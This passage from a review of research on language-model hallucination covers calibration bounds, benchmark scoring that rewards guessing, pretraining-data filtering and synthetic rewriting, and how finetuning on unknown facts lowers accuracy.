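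Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that adding statements of ignorance to the corpus does not solve this. A base model learns how often writers say they don't know something, which has little to do with what the model itself has learned. If one in ten texts about a certain kind of person says the birthday is unknown, a calibrated model will abstain on about one in ten birthday questions about such people and guess on the rest.

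The theory depends on base models being roughly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that they should be, because if $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would reduce the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. They also cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. But choosing among four options is much simpler than assigning probabilities to every possible statement, so these tests support the assumption only indirectly.

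Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in simulations that let them control how often each fact appeared. The rate of false outputs rose from about zero, roughly in line with the share of singleton facts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of false outputs, as the theory allows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe the data as invented records of personal details such as birth dates, degrees and employers. These facts are arbitrary by design, so the simulations don't show how much of a real corpus consists of arbitrary facts.

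### New statements and false statements

Das and Srivastava looked for the simplest property that makes errors unavoidable under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. They call it innovation, which means giving any probability to statements outside the training data. If the corpus contains only facts, every falsehood a model outputs must be new, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They proved that a model that innovates will almost always hallucinate.

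The proof assumes that facts are rare among all possible statements and that every statement outside the corpus is equally likely to be true. Suppose that the source contains at most 1,000 facts and that there are a million statements outside the corpus. Each of these statements then has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. If 10 per cent of a model's outputs are new, the theorem implies that, with 95 per cent probability, at least 9.8 per cent of its outputs are false. Limiting the new outputs to a few statements doesn't avoid this, because those statements are no more likely to be true than the others.

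One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the corpus grows, so they needed an extra assumption to rule out the possibility that enough data would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava rule it out without that assumption, as long as the model still produces new statements. More text can still help if it supplies missing facts, because a calibrated model then has to put less probability on statements it has not seen. But new text also brings new singletons, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows.

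Das and Srivastava's experiments add little to the proof. They trained simple models that predict each word from the few before it, using 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the rate of new outputs closely tracked the rate of "hallucinations". But they counted an output as a hallucination if a judge thought it could not be a review, so the experiments did not measure whether the outputs were true.

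### A source that contains falsehoods

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is a fact if the source can produce it and a hallucination otherwise. Das and Srivastava stress that the framework has no other notion of truth. If the source is Wikipedia, everything on it counts as a fact, and anything else a model outputs is a hallucination.

Under this definition, a model can repeat Wikipedia's wrong date for the title of Duke of Châtellerault without hallucinating. If it combines two articles to reach a true conclusion that neither states, that conclusion counts as a hallucination. When two articles contradict each other, both versions count as facts.

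The theorems therefore do not cover imitative falsehoods, and real corpora produce these in addition to guesses. Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's outputs repeat its source, that 5 per cent of those are false, and that the other 20 per cent are wrong guesses. The total share of falsehoods is

$$0.8\times 0.05+0.2=0.24.$$

Correcting every false statement in the source would reduce this figure from 24 to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and on a subject full of popular misconceptions, false statements in the source could account for most of the total. In either case, correcting them reduces only the first term.

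### New statements that are true

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is plausible for birthdays but not for science or mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the original assumptions a model has almost no chance of discovering anything, because nearly every new statement would be false. But models do make discoveries, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and published in July 2026.

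Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the statements a model chooses from this frontier have on average a probability $\gamma$ of being true, it will produce $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ false statements for each true one. That is one false statement per true one at $\gamma=0.5$ and nine at $\gamma=0.1$.

They tested this by finetuning two models to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The test materials were added to a public database after the models' training data ended. They varied how many training examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. More of these examples led to more correct formulas, even when the number of different combinations stayed the same. On unseen materials from the same version of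 the database as the training data, having more of them led to more new formulas, both correct and incorrect.

This weakens the case for treating singletons only as a source of error. But a singleton here was a combination of elements, and a model can learn chemical patterns from one combination and apply them to another. It can't do the same with birthdays, because one person's birthday doesn't help predict a stranger's.

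### Errors about facts the model has learned

Under the validity argument, a model trained on error-free text can make mistakes because it is badly suited to a task, as well as because facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. It can't reliably predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", because the pronoun that decides this is too far back. If both cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however accurate its training text.

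Current models have subtler limitations. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered "1".

A model can also fail to use a fact it has stored. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions in which a description fits two similar scientists until a final detail rules one of them out. They also asked about the relevant facts separately, with web search switched off. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models made many of these errors despite answering the separate questions correctly.

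In another set of 500 everyday questions, the prompt contained the information needed to answer. Hu and colleagues discuss the example of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the full set were 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek. These are trick questions, so the rates don't show how often such errors happen in normal use.

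Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the pretraining text, such as between short distances and walking, override the detail that matters. Their mathematical argument for this is weak because it assumes the prompt does not shift the balance between the competing answers. Their experiments are more informative, and show that a model may be wrong about something even when its corpus was accurate and complete enough to teach it the relevant facts.

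### Abstention

None of these theorems makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know".

Such a system can avoid errors despite the bound because it is uncalibrated. In the birthday example, suppose the model abstains for all 200 people whose birthdays it has not learned. It then produces no false dates, although it has learned no more birthdays than before. Known birthdays and "I don't know" now have a total probability of 1 under the model, but they make up only 80 per cent of the training text. This makes $\delta$ equal to 0.2, which cancels the 0.2 that previously forced the model to make errors.

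Pretraining encourages a model to guess, but later training can teach it to stop, because developers can then reward it for something other than predicting text. In the GPT-4 tests, the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. This fits Kalai and Vempala's theory, since a model that stops guessing no longer matches the frequencies in its training text.

A model that loses this kind of calibration can still judge how likely it is to be right, and it needs to judge this well to abstain at the right times. A model that abstained at random on 20 per cent of questions would withhold many correct answers and still make most of its errors.

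### Why guessing survives later training

Since developers can train models to abstain, the theorems do not explain why finished chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame how researchers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

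"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of ten. The grading instructions allow five or six points for a fair answer that contains factual errors, but only three or four for one that does not help the user, and a grader might well put "I don't know" in that lower category.

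Their proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model whose probability of being right is $c$ can expect to score

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $c>t$. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of three points makes it worthwhile above 75 per cent.

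The table applies different penalties to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for the older o4-mini, which rarely abstained, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often did.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score of o4-mini per 100 questions | Score of gpt-5-thinking-mini | Score for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The newer model scores higher once wrong answers carry a substantial penalty. But a model that never answered would beat both, so a penalty can also reward unhelpful refusals to answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither model was told about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when it is small and abstain when it is large.

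In 2026 they also tested whether current scoring discourages a simple method of reducing errors. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The method relies on the tendency of guesses to vary. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because some inconsistent answers were correct. A developer who compared models only by accuracy would therefore have rejected the method.

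The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in finished models it causes. Developers also care about what users want, and many users may prefer a doubtful answer to no answer. The incentive doesn't always prevail, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini when most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Better scoring would do little about the car wash example, where a model may be both confident and wrong.

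## Do filtering and rewriting make a corpus more accurate?

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training on it, and some also have a language model rewrite part of what remains. Both practices tend to raise benchmark scores. But the usual filters select pages by language, layout, style and subject, and nobody checks the pages' claims against a reference, so any gain in accuracy is a side effect. There may well be a gain, since a lecture handout is probably more accurate than a page of spam, but researchers have mostly measured test scores and prediction loss, not the share of false claims in the corpus.

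### From web page to training text

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline, the filtered DCLM corpus, in stages, and trained models to test each stage. Software first extracts each page's text from its HTML. Models trained on text from the extractor the team chose scored 24.1 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 20.7 for models trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text. A score of 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

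Simple rules then remove unsuitable pages. Mohri and colleagues applied three of these rules separately to a random sample of the DCLM pool. Keeping only English pages left 28.2 per cent of the tokens, dropping pages that repeat too many lines or phrases left 45.3 per cent, and requiring at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "with" left 50.4 per cent. Applying these and similar rules together left 13 per cent.

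Deduplication then removes text that closely matches text already in the corpus. Finally, a classifier scores each remaining document, and the software keeps the top 10 per cent. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, the whole process left 2.1 per cent of the tokens.

None of these stages would catch a wrong date. Suppose someone copies an accurate biography and changes the birth year from 1874 to 1847. The copy is still in English, is no more repetitive, and has just as many common words. Deduplication may remove one of the two versions, but it doesn't choose based on accuracy. The classifier gives both versions almost the same score because their wording is almost identical.

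Deduplication can still change which claim is most common. In the earlier treaty example, six pages had a wrong year copied from one source and four had the right one. If the six are near-identical and the four are not, deduplication leaves one wrong page and four right ones, and the wrong year's share falls from 60 to 20 per cent. But if the four right pages are copies of one encyclopedia entry and the six wrong ones are reworded, deduplication leaves six wrong pages and one right one, and the wrong year's share rises to 86 per cent.

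### What the classifiers learn to recognise

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a mostly machine-written finetuning set, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it learns the vocabulary of clear explanations, which popular but mistaken explanations largely share.

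Li and colleagues chose these examples because they gave the best benchmark scores. Using Wikipedia as the example of good text instead lowered the score on the 22 tasks from 41.0 to 35.7. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most, a plausible way to find reputable sources, gave a lower score than using no classifier (26.1 compared with 27.5). They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training data.

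The filtered text in DCLM-Baseline helps models learn facts. A model with seven billion parameters scored 50.8 on the MMLU exam after being trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, while one trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, which its developers filtered for educational value, scored 37.3. This does not establish that DCLM-Baseline contains a smaller share of false claims, because it may contain more text on the subjects the exam covers.

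*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline that selects for such subjects directly. It adds a second classifier, trained to recognise documents that resemble questions from nine benchmarks, and keeps a document if either classifier scores it highly enough. The pipeline obtained 50 billion tokens from one crawl, compared with 40 billion for the DCLM process, and the average score of a three-billion-parameter model rose from 50.5 to 51.9 per cent. A rise is unsurprising, because the same nine benchmarks were used to train the classifier and test the model. The classifier may not favour accurate pages, since a page with the wrong answer to an exam question may resemble the question as closely as a page with the right one.

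The pipeline also filters pages by web address, blocking addresses associated with adult content but not those of known propaganda sites.

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, lists "quality filtering to ensure accuracy" among the steps of curation, but its experiments used FineWeb-Edu's prompt, which asks a language model to judge educational value. The software groups pages with similar text, has the model judge a sample from each group, and keeps or discards the whole group if the verdicts mostly agree. If they don't, it splits the group and tries again. This saves a great deal of computing, but it means the software keeps or discards most pages without any model reading them. A false page about vaccines would probably be grouped with accurate pages on the same subject and could be kept along with them.

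### Educational content or encyclopedic style

For FineWeb-Edu, a large Llama model scored sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller classifier learned to imitate the scores. The developers then kept only pages that scored at least 3, which cut the FineWeb corpus from about 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, roughly 9 per cent of its original size.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much such scores depend on presentation. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They then scored both versions of each document with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that NVIDIA developed for its Nemotron-CC corpus.

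| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that newly reached a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6–7% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

An extra 6 per cent is substantial for a filter that keeps only about 9 per cent of the text. The researchers also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 from each with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. On average, the rewritten versions scored higher than the originals in every area.

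Some of this increase may be deserved, because people can learn more from a well-organised page than from a messy one with the same facts. To check whether the scores were too generous, the researchers had three master's students rate each of 100 documents by the Llama model's criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower, which suggests that the problem comes partly from the Llama model's scores and not only from the small classifier's imitation of them. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller.

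The experiment did not test whether either version was true, but it matters for accuracy because someone could improve a false article's chances of entering a corpus by making it look like an encyclopedia entry. If the article passes the filter, its formal style might also make a model more likely to learn its false claims, since models in the earlier LLaMA-2 experiments learned more readily from formal text than from informal text.

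### Scoring factual accuracy separately

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) splits educational value into six dimensions, including factual accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts, each up to 512 tokens long, and chose the better one on a given dimension. The instructions for factual accuracy cover correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. The model received only the excerpts and the instructions, so it could check facts only against what it had learned in training.

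A smaller model then learned to give each text a score $s$ that predicts the judge's choices. The predicted probability that the judge prefers text $j$ to text $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-s_i)}}.$$

If one text scores 2 and another 0, the predicted probability that the first wins the comparison is 0.88. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so no particular score marks the boundary between true and false. A text that contains errors can still win if the other text is worse.

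The smaller model's scores matched the choices of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, in 91.7 per cent of new comparisons, averaged over the six dimensions. This is good evidence that the smaller model imitates the judge, but Garrod and colleagues did not report checking the judge against human fact-checkers or a reference. If the judge chose a text that contained a popular misconception, the same choice by the smaller model would count as correct. The scores also partly reflect genre. Preschool materials formed two clusters on factual accuracy, and the team suggests that fairy tales may explain the lower-scoring one.

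One study scored 322 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and kept the 16.1 per cent that were above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. A median threshold removes half of the documents however accurate the corpus is. If only one document in 20 contained a serious error, most of the documents it removed would not contain one.

The team then trained models with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each. The web text made up 70 per cent of the training mix, and the rest was mathematics and code. They accidentally used different thresholds in one run, which was informative.

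| Web text | Percentile required for accuracy | For engagement | For structure | Mean score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | none | none | none | 38.1% |
| Edu-QuRating, as planned | 50 | 50 | 50 | 39.0% |
| Edu-QuRating, accidental version | 41.6 | 34.4 | 69.6 | 39.6% |

The best of these results came with a looser requirement for factual accuracy and a stricter one for teaching structure. Each mixture had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to credit the improvement to factual accuracy. The gains were mainly on school science questions and completing everyday stories, and were close to zero on the MMLU tests. To isolate the effect of the accuracy score, researchers would have to filter on it alone and test how often the model repeats false claims.

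Still, the separate score may measure something that FineWeb-Edu's score does not. Within this corpus, none of the six dimensions had a correlation above 0.33 with FineWeb-Edu's score. The correlations would probably be higher on unfiltered web text, because filtering had already removed low-scoring pages from this corpus.

### The case for no filter

Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers need to filter at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool and made five filtered versions: one for each of the three simple rules, one for all the rules together, and one for the full DCLM-Baseline process. They then trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, repeating the text in the longer runs.

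Unfiltered text was the worst choice for small models and short training runs. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of the five filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on unfiltered text when given enough training, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on it reached the lowest loss of all.

Part of the reason is that the full filtering process left only about 14 million tokens. A run of 11 billion tokens would repeat them nearly 800 times, compared with 16 times for the unfiltered sample. The team tested whether this scarcity explained the result by training on 100 million tokens from the strictest filter, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

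Low-grade text also seems to contain useful information. Larger models eventually did better when Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model improved even when there was several times as much scrambled text as text in the original sample. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are related. Strings of invented words, which contain no such information, did little lasting harm to larger models.

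They tested whether the result would hold for a real corpus by comparing the unfiltered text with the version that had passed all the simple rules, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to seven billion parameters. The larger the sample, the more training it took for the unfiltered text to produce the better model. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion, and larger models needed fewer passes.

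Extending these trends to the full 240-trillion-token pool gives a crossover at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Two methods of extrapolation give this figure, one with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and the other with a fixed number of passes. It is about 2,000 times the paper's best estimate for the largest training runs, $5\times10^{26}$ operations, and ten times a forecast for 2030. The pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample in the experiments, so the estimate could be far off. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important until computing power reaches roughly that level.

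The main measure was the model's loss on three other collections: C4 (filtered web text), FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia (text written by a language model). A model scores well if it predicts these texts, including any false statements in them. Three easy question-answering tests gave noisier but broadly similar results. Neither measure shows whether a model trained on unfiltered text would repeat more misconceptions.

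### False text that resembles good text

Mohri and colleagues do not expect all bad text to be harmless. They distinguish unusual text, which a large model can learn to treat separately, from text that gives a wrong continuation in an ordinary setting. A geography lesson that names Copenhagen as the capital of France affects how a model continues other geography lessons, whereas a scrambled page has little effect because it looks nothing like one. They describe false content that looks just like good text as a possible exception to their main result.

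They argue that such content is rare, based on a small study of documents that share keywords with MMLU questions. GPT-5-mini judged whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table shows the average numbers of documents and, among those that either supported or contradicted the answer, the share that contradicted it.

| Subject | Supporting | Contradicting | Contradicting share |
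|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

These figures are encouraging but cover only four academic subjects, partly chosen for their rare keywords. People who write about medical genetics often have some training in it. The share could be much higher for the superstitions and conspiracy theories in TruthfulQA, or for a subject that propagandists have targeted. The results also depend on GPT-5-mini's judgement, and the paper reports no human check of it.

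A quality classifier will give a high score to a false article that looks like a good one, so convincing false text is not a reason to use existing filters, however common it is. Filtering may even increase such articles' share of the text on a subject by removing accurate pages that are badly written.

### Rewriting and synthetic textbooks

Filtering can only select from text that people have published, and developers have begun to run short of it. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) says that the makers of FineWeb had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's HTML pages. Their only options seemed to be crawling the web themselves or generating text with a model. They then turned to Common Crawl's PDF files, which yielded about three trillion tokens.

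Microsoft popularised machine-written training text with its Phi models, which it has trained since 2023 partly on textbook-like lessons written by larger models. Hugging Face followed with Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks, articles and stories. NVIDIA instead built Nemotron-CC from existing web pages, using a model to reword weaker pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn better ones into other formats, such as questions and answers.

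Models can learn efficiently from synthetic text. Li and colleagues compared their own model with several others of seven or eight billion parameters, including Phi-3, which was trained partly on synthetic lessons. Phi-3 scored highest on a set of 22 tasks and second highest on MMLU. Microsoft has not released Phi-3's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the synthetic lessons contributed to these scores. Rewriting also presents the same fact in several wordings, which may help a model learn facts that appear only a few times in the original text.

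Rewriting a page does not necessarily make it more accurate. A faithful rewrite of a false page is still false, and it has the clear style that classifiers score highly. A rewrite that changes the page's claims may correct the error or introduce a new one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that earlier rewriting projects gave the model no explicit rules on how much it could change.

Suppose that a share $e$ of the claims in the original text is false, that the rewriting model corrects a share $c$ of these, and that it corrupts a share $n$ of the true ones. The new share of false claims is

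$$e'=e(1-c)+(1-e)n.$$

If a rewriting model corrects a fifth of the false claims in a hypothetical corpus where 5 per cent of claims are false, but corrupts 1 per cent of the true ones, the new error rate is 4 + 0.95 = 4.95 per cent. The two effects nearly cancel because true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. To improve a mostly accurate corpus, a rewriting model must therefore rarely damage a true claim.

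When a model writes a textbook without a source page, it can draw only on its training for facts. If it wrongly guesses a birthday it never learned, a second model trained on the textbook can repeat the mistake as an imitative falsehood. If the first model gives the same wrong date in hundreds of documents, the corpus contains a coherent error. Synthetic answers in finetuning sets can pass on errors in a similar way.

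Mohri and colleagues also suggest that if synthetic text works like extra good text, developers would need even more computing power before unfiltered web pages became a better choice than filtered ones.

### A human audit of machine-written documents

People can check synthetic text claim by claim if the dataset is small enough. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) did this in *SMOL* for 584 English documents, about 108,000 words in total, that a language model had written for a translation dataset. The researchers had already read more than a thousand candidates, mainly to remove questionable or dull ones.

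Three people rated each document and explained their ratings, citing sources. The possible ratings were no issues, minor issues, clear issues, fiction to which truth does not apply, and uncertain, for documents with a claim that would take more than ten minutes to verify. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.82 to 0.87 for each pair of raters. In the published dataset, a document counts as containing errors if even one rater found a minor or clear issue.

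The audit confirmed that some documents contained factual errors even after the researchers had selected and edited them. Its rules allowed outdated claims, such as one that Barack Obama is the president of the United States, so the number of documents marked as containing errors is probably too low when judged by what is true today.

The audit also doesn't show how often synthetic textbooks are wrong. Caswell and colleagues had asked for a wide mixture of texts, including recipes, stories and a dialogue about road rage in the style of Ernest Hemingway. Much of this text makes few factual claims.

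The dataset keeps the documents with errors. Professional translators translated between 66 and 584 of the documents into each of 100 languages, many of which have little other text for training. An English error can therefore reappear in dozens of languages, with few accurate pages to outweigh it. Because each document is labeled for accuracy, a developer can use them all to teach translation, where a false sentence is as useful as a true one, and leave out the faulty ones when training a model to answer questions.

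### Removing falsehoods and losing rare truths

Mohri and colleagues give a simple condition for when a filter improves a model's answer to a question. They assume that the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training examples, with more similar examples counting for more. Let $p$ be the share that supports the true answer, $a$ the fraction of these examples that the filter keeps, and $b$ the fraction of the others that it keeps. After filtering, the true answer's share is

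$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b/a}.$$

Filtering raises the share of right examples only if the fraction of wrong examples it keeps, $b$, is smaller than the fraction of right ones it keeps, $a$. If it keeps 80 per cent of the right examples and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, support for a true answer rises from 94 to 97 per cent, or from 20 to 33 per cent. In the second case, the model is still wrong more often than right. If the filter judges only style, and true and false pages are equally well written, $a$ equals $b$ and the share stays the same.

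Strict filters can also remove every page that states a particular fact. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, the full DCLM process kept 2.1 per cent of all tokens, or about 7.4 per cent of the English ones. The table shows how often a fact would disappear completely if a filter kept 7.4 per cent of English pages at random, and how often it would disappear if a hypothetical fact-checking filter wrongly removed one accurate page in ten.

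| Accurate pages that state the fact | Chance of losing all of them, DCLM rate | Chance, fact-checking filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | almost none |
| 100 | 0.04% | almost none |

Real filters favor well-written pages, so a fact on such a page is more likely to survive than it would be under random selection, while a fact on a badly formatted local history site is less likely to. In both columns, though, the loss falls mainly on rare facts, especially those that appear only once.

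A fact-checking filter would discard more true claims if it removed whole documents for a single error. Suppose that each document makes 40 claims and that 5 per cent of claims are false, independently of one another. Only 13 per cent of documents would be free of errors. Keeping just these would remove every false claim, but also 86 per cent of the true ones.

Removing single sentences would preserve far more text than rejecting whole documents. *FLUX* provides some evidence that this is practical, although it tested the removal of clutter, not false claims. Gowtham and colleagues' pipeline deleted individual lines where possible and kept 16 per cent more text than a version that judged only whole documents. The resulting model also scored higher.

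A fact-checking filter would also be least reliable on rare claims. A judge such as GPT-4.1-mini may be unable to distinguish a true but obscure claim from an invented one, and if instructed to penalise unsupported claims, it would penalise both. Strict removal is therefore safest on subjects such as vaccines, where good references exist and thousands of other pages have correct information. The filter might delete the only page that gives a minor official's birthplace correctly.

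## Why can finetuning on true facts make a model less accurate?

Finetuning a model only on true statements can still lower its accuracy when some of the facts are new to it. As the model learns them, it starts to give wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. The best-supported explanation so far is that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

### What a small set teaches

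In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that finetuning mainly teaches a style of output, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They finetuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They chose the Stack Exchange answers by votes, length and style.

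Annotators then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and at least as good as the older OpenAI model DaVinci003's 65 per cent of the time. They tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model finetuned on Alpaca, a machine-written set of 52,000 examples.

However, people can prefer a wrong answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, finetuned one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the LIMA set and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. But GPT-4o, judging the answers with LIMA's instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent.

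Raghavendra and colleagues also found that 100 examples removed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis requires only that a little added information bring out strong performance, not a model's best performance.

Style and accuracy are also hard to separate. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), opening an answer with "To find" leads a model to work step by step, which makes a correct answer more likely. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that later training changed weights in a model's early layers and affected the quality of its judgements, not only the format of its output.

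Finetuning can add facts too. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after their base model's training data ended, and finetuned the model on a question about each. The model's score on those questions rose from 8 to 65 out of 100. On questions that required one more step, such as naming the father of the year's most streamed singer, its score rose only from 12 to 37. Many of the remaining errors came from invented details about the events.

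### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Several researchers had suspected that finetuning on new facts would teach a model to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?"

They first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question in ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same type of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more drawn at random according to its probabilities, for a total of 170 answers per question.

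| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right in all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a random draw sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

These categories describe what one model knows, so a fact unknown to PaLM 2-S may be highly known to another. They seem to be accurate, since PaLM 2-S correctly answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions after finetuning on other facts.

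### The cost of learning new facts

Gekhman and colleagues finetuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data. If the researchers stopped training at that peak, the unknown examples did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its accuracy on test questions had fallen.

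A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the finetuning set that is both known and learned by the model, and $u$ is the share that is unknown and learned. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

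These averages understate the damage, because the test includes many questions that the model could never answer. When the finetuning set held only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts was 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the set. Learning where places are could lead to more errors about who founded companies, although the harm per unknown example was smaller (3.0 in the formula instead of 8.3).

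Finetuning on maybe-known facts produced an overall accuracy of 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for finetuning only on highly known facts, the ones the model knows best. Most of the gain came from other maybe-known facts, on which accuracy rose from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that finetuning teaches more than style, since the choice of examples affects how well a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

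They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training stopped at the best point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without this change. Training past that point no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

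### Two phases of learning

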